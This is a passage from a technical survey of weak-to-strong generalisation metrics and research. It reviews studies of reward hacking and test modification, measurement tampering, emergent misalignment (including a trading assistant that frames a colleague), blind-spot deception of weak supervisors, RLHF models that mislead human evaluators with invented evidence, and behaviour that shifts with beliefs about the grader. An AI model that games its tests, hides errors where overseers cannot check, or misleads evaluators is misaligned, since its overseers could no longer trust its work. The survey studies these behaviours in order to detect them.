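"Generalization Analogies" introduces 69 pairs of training and test sets. For each pair, a model learns to pick the better of two responses on one kind of task and is tested on another. The main model was LLaMA-30B. Some pairs cover unrelated subjects, such as Python programming and US history. Others distinguish between rules the model could have learned in training. In one, the better response is always the shorter one in training and always the longer one in the test. In another, the model trains on everyday instructions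 and exam questions, and the test items offer a reward for disobeying instructions. A simplified example asks for the name of an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100.

Clymer and colleagues define two scores:

elicitation = S / T

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

S is the model's accuracy on the test task after training on the other task. T is its accuracy after training on up to 650 examples of the test task itself, using the best of seven methods. If the test set contains a giveaway cue, T is the accuracy on a version without it. Z is the model's accuracy without any training, when it picks the response to which it assigns the higher probability as text.

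Suppose S is 60 per cent, Z is 45 and T is 90. Elicitation is then 0.67 and differential elicitation is 0.17. Like the supervision gap recovered, differential elicitation subtracts the model's untrained score. But it divides by T instead of T − Z, so even a method that raised S to T would score only 0.5 here. A model that has learned nothing can still score high on elicitation, since guessing between two responses would give 0.56.

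Training on Python gave high elicitation on the distant pairs, with 87 per cent on US history and 96 per cent on programs in an altered version of Python's syntax. But the same model often failed the conflict tests, which separate the intended rule from others. It chose blatantly disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for them, and accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones. Larger models did better on the distant pairs but, on average, no better on the conflict tests.

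It is less clear which rule the model had learned. Across all tests, it chose the intended answer 66 per cent of the time and the more probable text 70 per cent of the time. If it had learned to pick probable text, it should have done so most consistently after training on data where that rule worked well, but Clymer and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.2). They suggest that training may instead pick up features that are common in pretraining text, such as a helpful and agreeable persona, but they consider the evidence for this weak too.

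Clymer and colleagues selected 15 difficult pairs for their benchmark. Ordinary fine-tuning achieved a differential elicitation of 4 per cent. The best method, which judges responses by a direction in the model's internal activations, achieved 12 per cent, about a quarter of the possible 48. It was close to chance or worse on six of the 15 pairs. The researchers chose these pairs partly because ordinary fine-tuning did badly on them, so the comparison probably overstates the best method's advantage somewhat.

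### Correct knowledge behind a wrong answer

A model can give the wrong answer even though its activations contain the right one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to do this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes a systematic mistake when it contains the name Bob. In addition problems with Bob's name, for example, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. For 42 + 31, it accepts 83 and rejects 73.

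The researchers then trained linear probes on the models' activations for prompts that named Alice. On these prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to predict either one. The two differ when a prompt names Bob and the question is one where he and Alice disagree. On those questions, a probe that perfectly tracks the truth has a ROC AUC of 1, while one that perfectly tracks Bob's answers has a ROC AUC of 0.

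Probes on the middle layers of the models mostly tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the output.

The researchers measured success with a version of PGR that uses the probe's ROC AUC. The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap when a probe trained on Alice's prompts was applied to Bob's. In a harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87 and the best method scored 0.79, recovering about 75 per cent of the gap.

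This version of PGR is also unreliable when the gap is small. On questions about who wrote which book, the floor and ceiling both rounded to 0.64, and PGR ranged from about −24 to 5 depending on the method. To limit the effect on the overall result, Mallen and colleagues averaged the ROC AUCs across datasets before calculating PGR.

These conditions favoured the probe, since fine-tuning had taught every model to give the correct answers under one of the two names, which may have made the truth unusually easy to find in its activations. The result also concerns only what an overseer can read from a model. The quirky models still gave Bob's wrong answers, however good the probe was.

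Later studies made the hidden knowledge harder to find. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, but the researchers could recover it by questioning the model and by examining its activations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) replaces the probe with a second persona, trained inside the model to reveal what the model knows.

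### Good readings from an empty vault

Developers sometimes train a model on measurements of an outcome instead of human judgements, and a capable model may find ways to change the measurements. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests could alter the tests. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for studying this problem.

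One of them turns the diamond thought experiment of Christiano, Cotra and Xu into short computer programs. A protector and a robber act on a virtual vault, and three measurements then check its contents for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond". When all three readings are good, the program is a "real positive" if the diamond is still there and a "fake positive" if it is gone. In one fake positive, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the code that reports the other two readings.

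The training data include 5,000 trusted programs, in which the readings always match the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40 per cent are real positives and 10 per cent are fake. The model has the readings for all of them, but no label shows which positives are fake. Its score is the ROC AUC for telling real positives from fake ones. Since real and fake positives both have perfect readings, a model that has only learned to predict readings should do little better than chance.

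One of the more successful techniques uses disagreement between measurements. If two readings indicate a diamond and the third does not, something has probably interfered with the vault, even if nobody knows which reading is right. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish cases of disagreement from trusted cases, then applied it to programs where all the readings were good.

Four techniques, including this one, beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. This technique also did best on a set of stories in which an AI has a profit target and may fake its accounts, but it was still far from perfect. Some simpler methods scored below chance on the stories, meaning they tended to rate fake successes above real ones. In the dataset closest to ordinary practice, where the measurements are test cases and the task is to judge whether a computer program is correct, no technique was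 clearly better than the simplest baselines.

These results may be too optimistic about capable models, because Roger and colleagues built the tampering into the data and did not train anything to avoid detection. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) examines what models do on their own when the tests in a coding task contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions must fail these tests, so a model's pass rate measures how often it cheats. Some models passed by modifying the tests, and others used more elaborate tricks.

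### Whether cheating spreads

Reward hacking means exploiting a flawed reward without doing the intended task. A model that learns one such trick may have learned only that trick or something more general about how to behave. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* found that models trained to exploit flaws in some tasks sometimes exploited flaws in others.

A more worrying possibility is emergent misalignment, where narrow training leads to broad misbehaviour such as deception or sabotage. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for this in a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking. The model gave no misaligned answers on the main evaluation, but an internal feature associated with a toxic persona was more active than in a comparison model. This may be an early warning that the evaluation missed.

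In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce a stronger result from Anthropic, whose models had learned to hack coding tasks and then misbehaved on unrelated evaluations. They gave four open models coding problems with known loopholes. Most of the models learned to hack, but the misbehaviour did not consistently spread to unrelated evaluations.

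In one evaluation, the model is a trading assistant that can expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. Two training runs of a seven-billion-parameter model differed only in their random seed, but the model did this in 65 per cent of trials after one run and 39 per cent after the other. After both runs, it gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 8 per cent of the time. Averaging all the evaluations would make the misbehaviour look moderate everywhere, when most of it came from one scenario. A version of this model trained without the loopholes also became slightly more misaligned, so not all of the increase was due to hacking.

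In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found clearer spread in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect test cases, so that it had to cheat to pass. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. The evidence that cheating can spread is fairly good, but how far it spreads seems to depend heavily on the model and the training setup.

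### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

When better labels are not available, developers can instead use inoculation prompting. They ask for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt, then remove the request when the model is in use.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrate the idea with training answers that are all in Spanish and capital letters. When they added an instruction to the training prompts saying that the model always speaks Spanish, the trained model answered ordinary prompts in English but still often used capitals. They propose that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training does less to change how the model behaves in general.

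Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method on two simple conflict tests. In one, the model had to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4, and the others had 0 to 2. The test data reversed this pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance have higher scores recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern.

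The other test measured whether the model agreed with users who were wrong. In training, the user's proposed answer to a maths problem was always right, so the model could learn either to check the answer or simply to agree. (*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses the same design.) Telling the model in training to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct made it agree less with wrong users later, but replacing "behave" with "respond" made the instruction much less effective.

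The evidence that inoculation prompting stops misbehaviour from spreading is mixed. Jose and Stastny found that models trained with these prompts still learned to hack, but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had not learned to. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit, and in two of their evaluations the models trained with inoculation prompts misbehaved the most. The positive result is more reliable, at least for the single model and set of problems it covers, because Jose and Stastny did five runs for each condition, while Golechha and colleagues trained only one model for each prompt.

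The method also has limits that matter for weak-to-strong training. Wichers and colleagues point out that developers must know the unwanted behaviour in advance to describe it. A human supervisor with an unnoticed blind spot could not write the right prompt. The trained model may also still be able to produce the behaviour. In two of the six models Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave when a prompt asked it to, and Tan and colleagues could still bring out broad misalignment with some prompts.

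Two related methods also leave the labels unchanged. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* generates responses using prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the model as if the prompts had allowed it. This reduced several kinds of cheating, including code written only to pass incorrect tests. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which is closer to the weak-to-strong problem, adds a label for how strong the evaluation is, so that the model might learn how behaviour should change under better oversight. The evidence for it so far comes from two deliberately small experiments.

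### A goal or one more rule

A model that passes a conflict test may have the intended goal, or it may follow another rule that also fits the new data. Suppose the garden centre's manager thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the botanist sorts by light, a 30 per cent chance that she sorts by leaf colour, and a 20 per cent chance that she sorts by habitat (whether a plant grows wild in forests or open country). He tests her on plants with misleading leaves and she gets them all right, but the habitat rule gives the same answers as the light rule on these plants.

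This rules out leaf colour. The chance that she sorts by light rises to 0.5/0.7, or 71 per cent, and the chance that she sorts by habitat rises to 29 per cent, so light is still two and a half times as likely as habitat. He would need sun-loving plants from forest clearings to separate those two rules, and even then she could be using another rule he has not thought of.

Suitable test items may not exist for some rules. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do well on all their tasks by imitating human judgement. If people supply the answer key, no test item can detect the kind of human simulator that Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe.

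Repeated conflict tests still narrow down which rule a model might be following. If the model gives the intended answers on many tests, each designed against a different rival rule, the remaining rivals must agree with the intended rule in all those situations. A developer who only needs the model to work in similar situations may not care whether it has a goal in any deeper sense. This argument is weakest for models more capable than people, because their work may involve situations that nobody could include in a test.

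Asking a model what it believes also does not reliably show whether it has learned the intended goal. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this belief when asked directly, applied it to related tasks and defended it in debates. Jose and Stastny hoped the belief would limit the misalignment caused by learning to hack, as an inoculation prompt is meant to. Instead, after learning to hack, these models had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without training on the documents. The model's answers about its beliefs were therefore a misleading guide to how it would respond to further training.

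Højmark and colleagues get closer to testing for a goal by changing what the model believes while keeping the task the same. They fine-tune two copies of a model on fictional documents about programming style. In one copy's documents, the grader (whatever scores the model's work) rewards a certain feature and the user prefers the opposite. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

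grader gap = rate of the feature when the grader wants it and the user does not − rate when the user wants it and the grader does not

If the first copy uses the feature 70 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that uses the feature at the same rate whatever it believes about the grader would have a gap of zero. Other versions replace the user with the developer.

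The gap tended to grow during a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. It was 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards, compared with 33 in the original model. To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly showed whom each model had learned to please.

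This is better evidence of a goal than a single conflict test, because the behaviour changes with the belief. It depends on documents changing what a model believes, which the results of Jose and Stastny call into question. But they found that documents worked well for new associations and badly for overriding old ones, and a fictional grader's taste in programming style is a new association. Even a large gap would not show why a model wants the grader's approval. The model might value approval for its own sake or be protecting some other goal from being trained away.

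Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to honesty. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it cannot finish the task without it. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more in a late version of o3 than in an early one. A model like the late version could pass an ordinary test that pits honesty against finishing the task just because it assumed the test rewarded honesty.

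## Students that do well only where the supervisor can check

Suppose the garden centre's manager knows roses well but hardly anything about ferns. If the botanist sorts the roses carefully and the ferns carelessly, the manager's checks will find nothing wrong. PGR wouldn't reveal the pattern either, because it counts all correct answers together, regardless of which items they are on. Researchers can see it only by comparing the student's performance on items its supervisor can judge with its performance on the rest.

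### Mistakes on items only the student knows

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, developed a measure for students that do well only where the supervisor can check. In their main task, models picked the more harmless of two responses. The models ranged from the smallest GPT-2 to Mistral-7B, and the researchers ran further tests on Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

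They first trained the supervisor and the strong model on 4,000 correctly labelled pairs to find out what each knows. A model counts as knowing a test pair if it gives the harmless response a probability of at least 75 per cent. This sorts the pairs into four groups. The important group is the pairs that only the strong model knows, because the supervisor could not reliably notice a mistake on them.

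The researchers then trained two students from the same strong model. One learned only from the supervisor's labels, while the other also had a second objective that conflicts with harmlessness. In the "explicit" version, training rewarded the second student for preferring a harmful response whenever it already leaned that way. In the "implicit" version, which is closer to normal practice, the student also trained on 4,000 correctly labelled pairs about helpfulness. Helpfulness can conflict with harmlessness because a helpful answer to a dangerous question may be harmful.

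The second student gets some pairs wrong that the first gets right. Yang and colleagues call these losses the conflict tax, and they define

deception score = lost pairs that only the strong model knows / all lost pairs

Suppose the first student gets 700 of 1,000 test pairs right and the second loses 80 of them:

| Who knows the pair | Right without the conflict | Lost with the conflict |
|---|---|---|
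| Both models | 300 | 12 |
| Only the strong model | 210 | 32 |
| Only the supervisor | 60 | 10 |
| Neither | 130 | 26 |

The deception score is 32/80, or 0.40. If the 80 losses had been spread randomly across the 700 pairs, the score would have been about 210/700, or 0.30, so only the difference of about 0.10 suggests that losses concentrate where the supervisor lacks knowledge.

If the supervisor gets 600 pairs right and the ceiling model gets 800, the conflict lowers PGR from 0.5 to 0.1, assuming the second student corrects no other pairs. PGR would fall just as much if all 80 losses were on pairs the supervisor knows, where it could have noticed them.

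When Yang and colleagues trained reward models, the deception scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some passed 0.5 with the smallest supervisor. Scores were higher with stronger students and lower with stronger supervisors. Most students trained without the conflict, and some trained with it, were still more accurate than their supervisors, so their PGR would have been positive.

The pattern was similar when the researchers trained students on the supervisor's choices rather than its probabilities. But in that setting, students of the two smallest supervisors were less accurate than their supervisors. Their PGR would have been negative, which would itself have been a warning.

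Some of the increase is expected, because a stronger model knows more of the pairs that its supervisor does not know. Yang and colleagues checked this with GPT-2-XL as supervisor. The deception score grew faster than this group's share of the test set, especially with the explicit conflict, and they concluded that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive. A better comparison would use the group's share of the pairs that the first student got right, since only those can be lost. They also ran each experiment only once.

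Bootstrapping through an intermediate model, as in the chess experiments, helped somewhat, but much of the problem remained. The conflicting objective applied only at the last step, when the intermediate model supervised Mistral-7B. Deception scores were consistently lower than with direct supervision, and accuracy improved, so PGR would also have shown an improvement. Yang and colleagues suggest that the intermediate model knows some of the pairs the original supervisor does not.

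### Whether this is deception

Deception usually means deliberately causing someone to believe something false. The deception score only counts right and wrong answers, so it does not show that the student has worked out what its supervisor knows, or that it uses this to choose where to make mistakes. Yang and colleagues suggest that students perceive the limits of their supervisors' knowledge, but they did not test this directly.

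A simpler explanation is that the supervisor is by definition either uncertain or wrong on these pairs. A student trained on its labels will therefore be less confident in the right answer on them, and a second objective can easily make it choose the wrong one.

This fits the example that Yang and colleagues give, in which a user asks about ways to steal electricity. The supervisor gave the harmless response a probability of 43 per cent, and the strong model trained on true labels gave it 99 per cent. The student trained on weak labels alone was barely right, at 53 per cent, and adding the helpfulness data lowered this to 30 per cent. The larger drop, from 99 to 53, therefore came from the weak labels, before there was any conflict.

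This could also explain why a promising remedy failed. Yang and colleagues trained students only on labels that the supervisor had got right with high confidence, but deception scores did not improve. They speculate that students may infer the supervisor's weak areas from the missing labels. But such a student gets no guidance on the difficult pairs, so its answers there would be just as easy to change.

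Comparing pairs on which the first student was equally confident could separate the explanations. If the losses were still concentrated on pairs the supervisor did not know, the student's uncertainty could not fully explain them, though this would not establish intent.

The score is still useful, because a supervisor will miss these mistakes whatever causes them. "Blind-spot loss" would be a more accurate name.

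Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, use a related measure that needs no conflicting objective:

blind-spot deception = errors where the student is confident and the supervisor is unsure / all the student's errors

A threshold sets what counts as confident or unsure. With a threshold of 0.1, an error counts if the student gives the correct response a probability below 0.4 and the supervisor gives it a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If 50 of a student's 200 errors meet both conditions, the score is 0.25, whereas PGR treats all 200 errors alike. The score leaves out cases where the supervisor is confidently wrong, so it focuses on errors the student did not simply copy.

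Osooli and colleagues tested four combinations of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on two sets of preference data. Of the quantities they studied, the variance of the student's scores was most strongly associated with blind-spot deception, and they propose it as an early warning sign. Some of this association may be built into the measures, because a student whose scores lie further from 0.5 will also make more errors that count as confident. As with the deception score, a student could score high on blind-spot deception without any intent to deceive, just by being overconfident.

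A more direct test compares what a model does with what it says it did. *When Agents Collude* (2026) does this for AI agents under pressure to misbehave. A weaker model trained for honesty gives feedback on a stronger model's own attempts at a task. The evaluation scores harmful actions and deceptive reports separately, and checks whether the model keeps up the deception when asked follow-up questions.

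### Approval and correctness

With human supervisors, researchers can compare how often people approve a model's answers with how often the answers are correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports both rates before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

They used two tasks. In the first, a seven-billion-parameter model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice. In the second, a model of the same size wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. The researchers could check the answers against an answer key and the programs against a large set of tests.

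Training used cheaper substitutes for human judgement. For the questions, the researchers tried a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on users' preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes for each question and ten minutes for each program. The passages were about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), too long for most people to read in three minutes. Those evaluating programs could write tests and run the code.

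| Task | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, so the gap between approval and correctness widened. The last two columns cover only items the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which items it got wrong cannot explain the increase.

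The gap between the curves depends on two kinds of human error:

approval − correctness = share of all answers that are wrong but accepted − share that are right but rejected

Suppose half the answers are correct, and evaluators accept 40 per cent of the wrong ones and reject 40 per cent of the right ones. Approval is then 50 per cent, the same as correctness, even though the evaluators misjudge 40 per cent of the answers. If they start accepting 65 per cent of the wrong answers, approval rises to 62.5 per cent. A gap of zero between approval and correctness therefore doesn't mean that evaluators can judge the answers, and researchers should also report how often they accept wrong ones.

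The evaluators seemed to try just as hard after the model was trained. They still used the full three minutes for questions, and they spent slightly longer on programs. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent but failed the evaluator's first test.

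As a control, the researchers trained models with a reward for true correctness. Correctness improved, and the rate of accepting wrong answers rose much less. If this control is the ceiling and the original model is the floor, a PGR based on correctness would be close to zero for the models trained on the substitute rewards. It would correctly show that they had learned almost nothing useful, but it would not show that their mistakes had become harder to spot. A PGR based on approval would be badly misleading because approval rose only slightly or even fell for the control, so the models that misled people would look better than the ceiling.

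### A failed replication

The size of the effect is in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the question-answering experiment. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could judge how persuasive an argument sounded but not whether it was true. The model being trained was given only the start of the passage, less than a tenth of the average passage length. According to GPT-4o, this excerpt lacked the information needed to answer the question in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases.

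Chandna and colleagues re-ran the version with the general reward model. With roughly the original setup, the reward again rose while accuracy fell somewhat. They then gave both models enough of the text, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent along with the reward. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other two changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems fragile even when the passages are cut short.

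The original researchers replied that limited information is part of a realistic human evaluation. That is a reasonable defence of limiting what the evaluators see, since they often have too little time to check everything. It is a weaker defence of hiding most of the passage from the model, because a weak-to-strong experiment is meant to represent a student that knows more than its supervisor, and here the student usually could not have known the answer.

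Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so their replication does not overturn the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models. They also did not re-run the programming experiment, where the shortening affected only about a third of the problems. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but their results suggest that the original study's acceptance rates are a poor guide to how much this happens in ordinary training.

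### Robustness, fairness and privacy

A supervisor may also have good qualities that its labels do not fully convey. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, tested four of them, using a Pythia model with 14 million parameters to supervise one with 410 million:

- fairness, measured by the difference between how often the model predicts a high income for men and for women
- robustness to unfamiliar style, measured by accuracy at judging sentiment in reworded text, such as text with Shakespearean vocabulary
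- adversarial robustness, measured by accuracy on text that someone has altered to fool the model
- privacy, measured by how much of an email from its training data the model reproduces when given the beginning

They counted a property as generalising from weak to strong if the student did better than its supervisor and the ceiling model did better than the student.

| Which models had extra training for the property | Fairness | Unfamiliar style | Adversarial robustness | Privacy |
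|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervisor only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Supervisor and student | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The middle row is the best test of whether the labels themselves pass on a property. A "yes" there requires the student to surpass its supervisor, so some transfer may have occurred even where the answer is "no". When only the supervisor had extra fairness training, the student also became fairer. Extra training raised the supervisor's adversarial robustness from 71 to 78 per cent, and the student's robustness also improved but stayed below the supervisor's.

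The bottom row is harder to interpret because the student received its own training for each property, so the supervisor may have contributed little to its improvement. A useful comparison would be a student with the same extra training but labels from an ordinary supervisor. The adversarial robustness result also disappeared when the supervisor had 70 million parameters.

Little of the supervisor's gain in privacy carried over to the student through the labels. Privacy training reduced the supervisor's extraction rate, the share of the hidden text it reproduced, from 18 to 14 per cent, but the student's rate fell only from 45 to 44 per cent. Training the student for privacy as well brought its rate down to 26 per cent, still higher than the supervisor's. Pawelczyk and colleagues explain that the student learns from a separate set of emails, which the supervisor's privacy training does not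 protect, and that larger models tend to memorise more of their training data.

An ordinary PGR, calculated from task accuracy, would not have shown most of this. For fairness and adversarial robustness, it would mainly have shown the accuracy lost through the extra training, which was at most 1.5 per cent. For privacy, a PGR calculated from the property itself would be meaningless, because the ceiling model was no better than the supervisor.

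### Unsafe requests and toxic text

Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, calculated PGR for safety-related outcomes, using small, old models from GPT-1 to GPT-2-medium.

The safety task was to recognise unsafe requests. The supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling 0.863, for a PGR of 0.181. Combining the votes of several supervisors raised the student's score to 0.754, but PGR fell to 0.174 because the supervisors' score rose more, to 0.731. A developer who chose between the two methods by PGR would pick the one that misses more unsafe requests or wrongly flags more safe ones.

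For toxicity, the models continued a piece of text, and an automatic tool scored how toxic the result was. The average was 0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling. Lower is better here, but the formula still works because both differences are negative:

PGR = (0.222 − 0.259) / (0.200 − 0.259) = 0.63

Ye and colleagues instead report 0.373, the share of the gap that remained. By this measure, the student recovered much more of the gap for toxicity than for recognising unsafe requests. But an average can improve even if a model still occasionally writes something extremely toxic, so a developer would also need to know how often that happens.

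The legal task was to decide whether an excerpt from a privacy policy was relevant to a question. Students again did better than their supervisors but worse than the ceiling.

These results cover only part of what people usually mean by safety, because a model could be good at recognising unsafe requests and still comply with them. In one example from Ye and colleagues, the supervisor and the student both failed to recognise an unsafe request and answered it.

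## Estimating success without true labels

When a model works on problems nobody can check, researchers have only its answers, the supervisor's labels and perhaps the models' activations. Burns and colleagues suggest three properties of intended generalisation that might be measurable from these alone. The student should be able to disagree with its supervisor when the supervisor is wrong. The intended concept should be natural to the student, so that eliciting it doesn't require changing the student much. And the student's answers should be consistent, both logically and across many prompts.

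A student that has learned the wrong thing can still have all three properties, so we need to know how strongly each one indicates success. Disagreement has the most developed theory.

### When disagreement is improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call the disagreement between student and supervisor the misfit. Their theorem covers tasks with numerical answers, where misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels:

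student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

Both errors are average squared differences from the true values. The theorem has three conditions:

- Training finds the function with the smallest misfit among all those the student could learn.
- This set of functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. This holds when training adjusts only a model's final linear layer.
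- The set contains the target, the function that gives the true values.

The proof is short. Let s be the student's predictions, w the weak labels and g the true values. Since g − w = (g − s) + (s − w), squaring both sides and averaging over all items gives

supervisor error = student error + misfit + 2 × average of (g − s)(s − w)

The theorem follows if the last term is never negative. To check this, move the student a small fraction t of the way towards the target, to s + t(g − s). Convexity guarantees that the student could have learned this function too. Its misfit is

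misfit + 2t × average of (g − s)(s − w) + t² × student error

This can't be smaller than the original misfit, because training already minimized it. The two added terms must therefore sum to at least zero. Dividing them by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves only the average, which must also be at least zero.

Geometrically, the student is the projection of the weak labels onto the set of functions it can learn, meaning the function in that set closest to the weak labels. If the set also contains the target, the student is at least as close to the target as the weak labels are.

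### One misfit, three outcomes

Suppose the garden centre's manager writes down how many hours of sun each plant needs. He goes by leaf colour, and writes 5 for one pot and 9 for another. The botanist sees that both are the same species, so she gives them the same number. The closest she can get to his labels is 7 for each. She differs from him by 2 hours on each pot, so the misfit is 4. Whether she has improved on his labels depends on how much sun the plants actually need.

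| True hours of sun | Supervisor error | Misfit | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 and 10 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| 5 and 9 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The theorem's conditions hold in the first two rows, and the botanist's error is 4 lower than the manager's in both. The ceiling's error would be zero here, so PGR is the misfit divided by the supervisor's error. That gives 0.8 in the first row but 0.31 in the second. Even when the theorem applies, misfit measures the size of the improvement but not how much of the gap remains, which can't be determined without true labels.

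In the third row, the two pots are different varieties and the manager was right. The botanist can't represent the target, so disagreeing with the manager only makes her less accurate. When Charikar and colleagues swapped their models' roles, so that the better model supervised the worse one, misfit likewise matched the loss in accuracy.

Misfit also fails if the student is not the closest fit to the weak labels. A botanist who wrote 20 for both pots would have a misfit of 173. If the plants need 6 hours, her actual error would be 196, but the formula would cap it at 5 − 173 = −168, which is impossible. If misfit were used as a general score, any disagreement with the weak labels would raise it, however senseless. With yes-or-no answers, a student that disagrees with a 70 per cent accurate supervisor on 20 per cent of items could be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent accurate.

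The experiments by Charikar and colleagues mostly met the conditions or came close, and the improvement was usually similar to the misfit. In one test, they trained MolBERT, a model pretrained on molecules, to predict physical properties from the labels of each of eight much smaller models. They proposed choosing the student with the smallest value of supervisor error minus misfit. This rule picked the best of the eight students on two datasets and the fourth best on the third.

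On one of the datasets where the rule worked, all eight students had larger errors than the simple formula allows. On the other, the formula gave negative errors for four of the students. Charikar and colleagues have a second theorem for such cases, which adds one term for a target that the student can only approximate and another for a limited number of weak labels. Halving the second term takes 16 times as many weak labels. The selection rule also requires true labels, because it uses the supervisor's true error.

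### Beyond squared error

Most weak-to-strong experiments use classification, where models output probabilities and training minimises cross-entropy. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the argument to KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, but still requires the convexity condition. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) proves a version for a broad family of error measures, including squared error and KL divergence.

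Mulgund and Pabbaraju's result for classification requires an unusual form of training. KL divergence depends on which set of probabilities comes first. If the student gives an item a 90 per cent chance of being a yes and the supervisor gives it 60 per cent, the divergence is 0.23 with the student first and 0.31 with the supervisor first. Ordinary training minimises the divergence with the supervisor first, but the theorem requires the student first. Ordinary classifiers also don't form a convex set, so they train a weighted average of many classifiers on top of the strong model. When they used 100 classifiers, misfit tracked the improvement well.

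Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, drop both convexity and the requirement that the student can represent the target. Their inequality applies to the average over many possible training runs:

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit + remainder

The remainder is the student's typical distance from the truth multiplied by its typical distance from the average of all the supervisors that could have produced this student. If the student matches that average, the remainder is zero and the misfit is again a guaranteed improvement. This is a more realistic account of why students improve, but it doesn't make misfit usable without labels. Measuring the first distance requires true labels, and Xu and colleagues say that the average supervisor generally can't be computed directly, although a group of supervisors may approximate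 it.

### Comparing what the two models can represent

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) proposes a measure based on the models' internal representations before the student is trained. The paper treats fine-tuning as learning a weighted sum of features that the model already has. The measure is the size of P_s(I − P_w), where P_s and P_w are projections.

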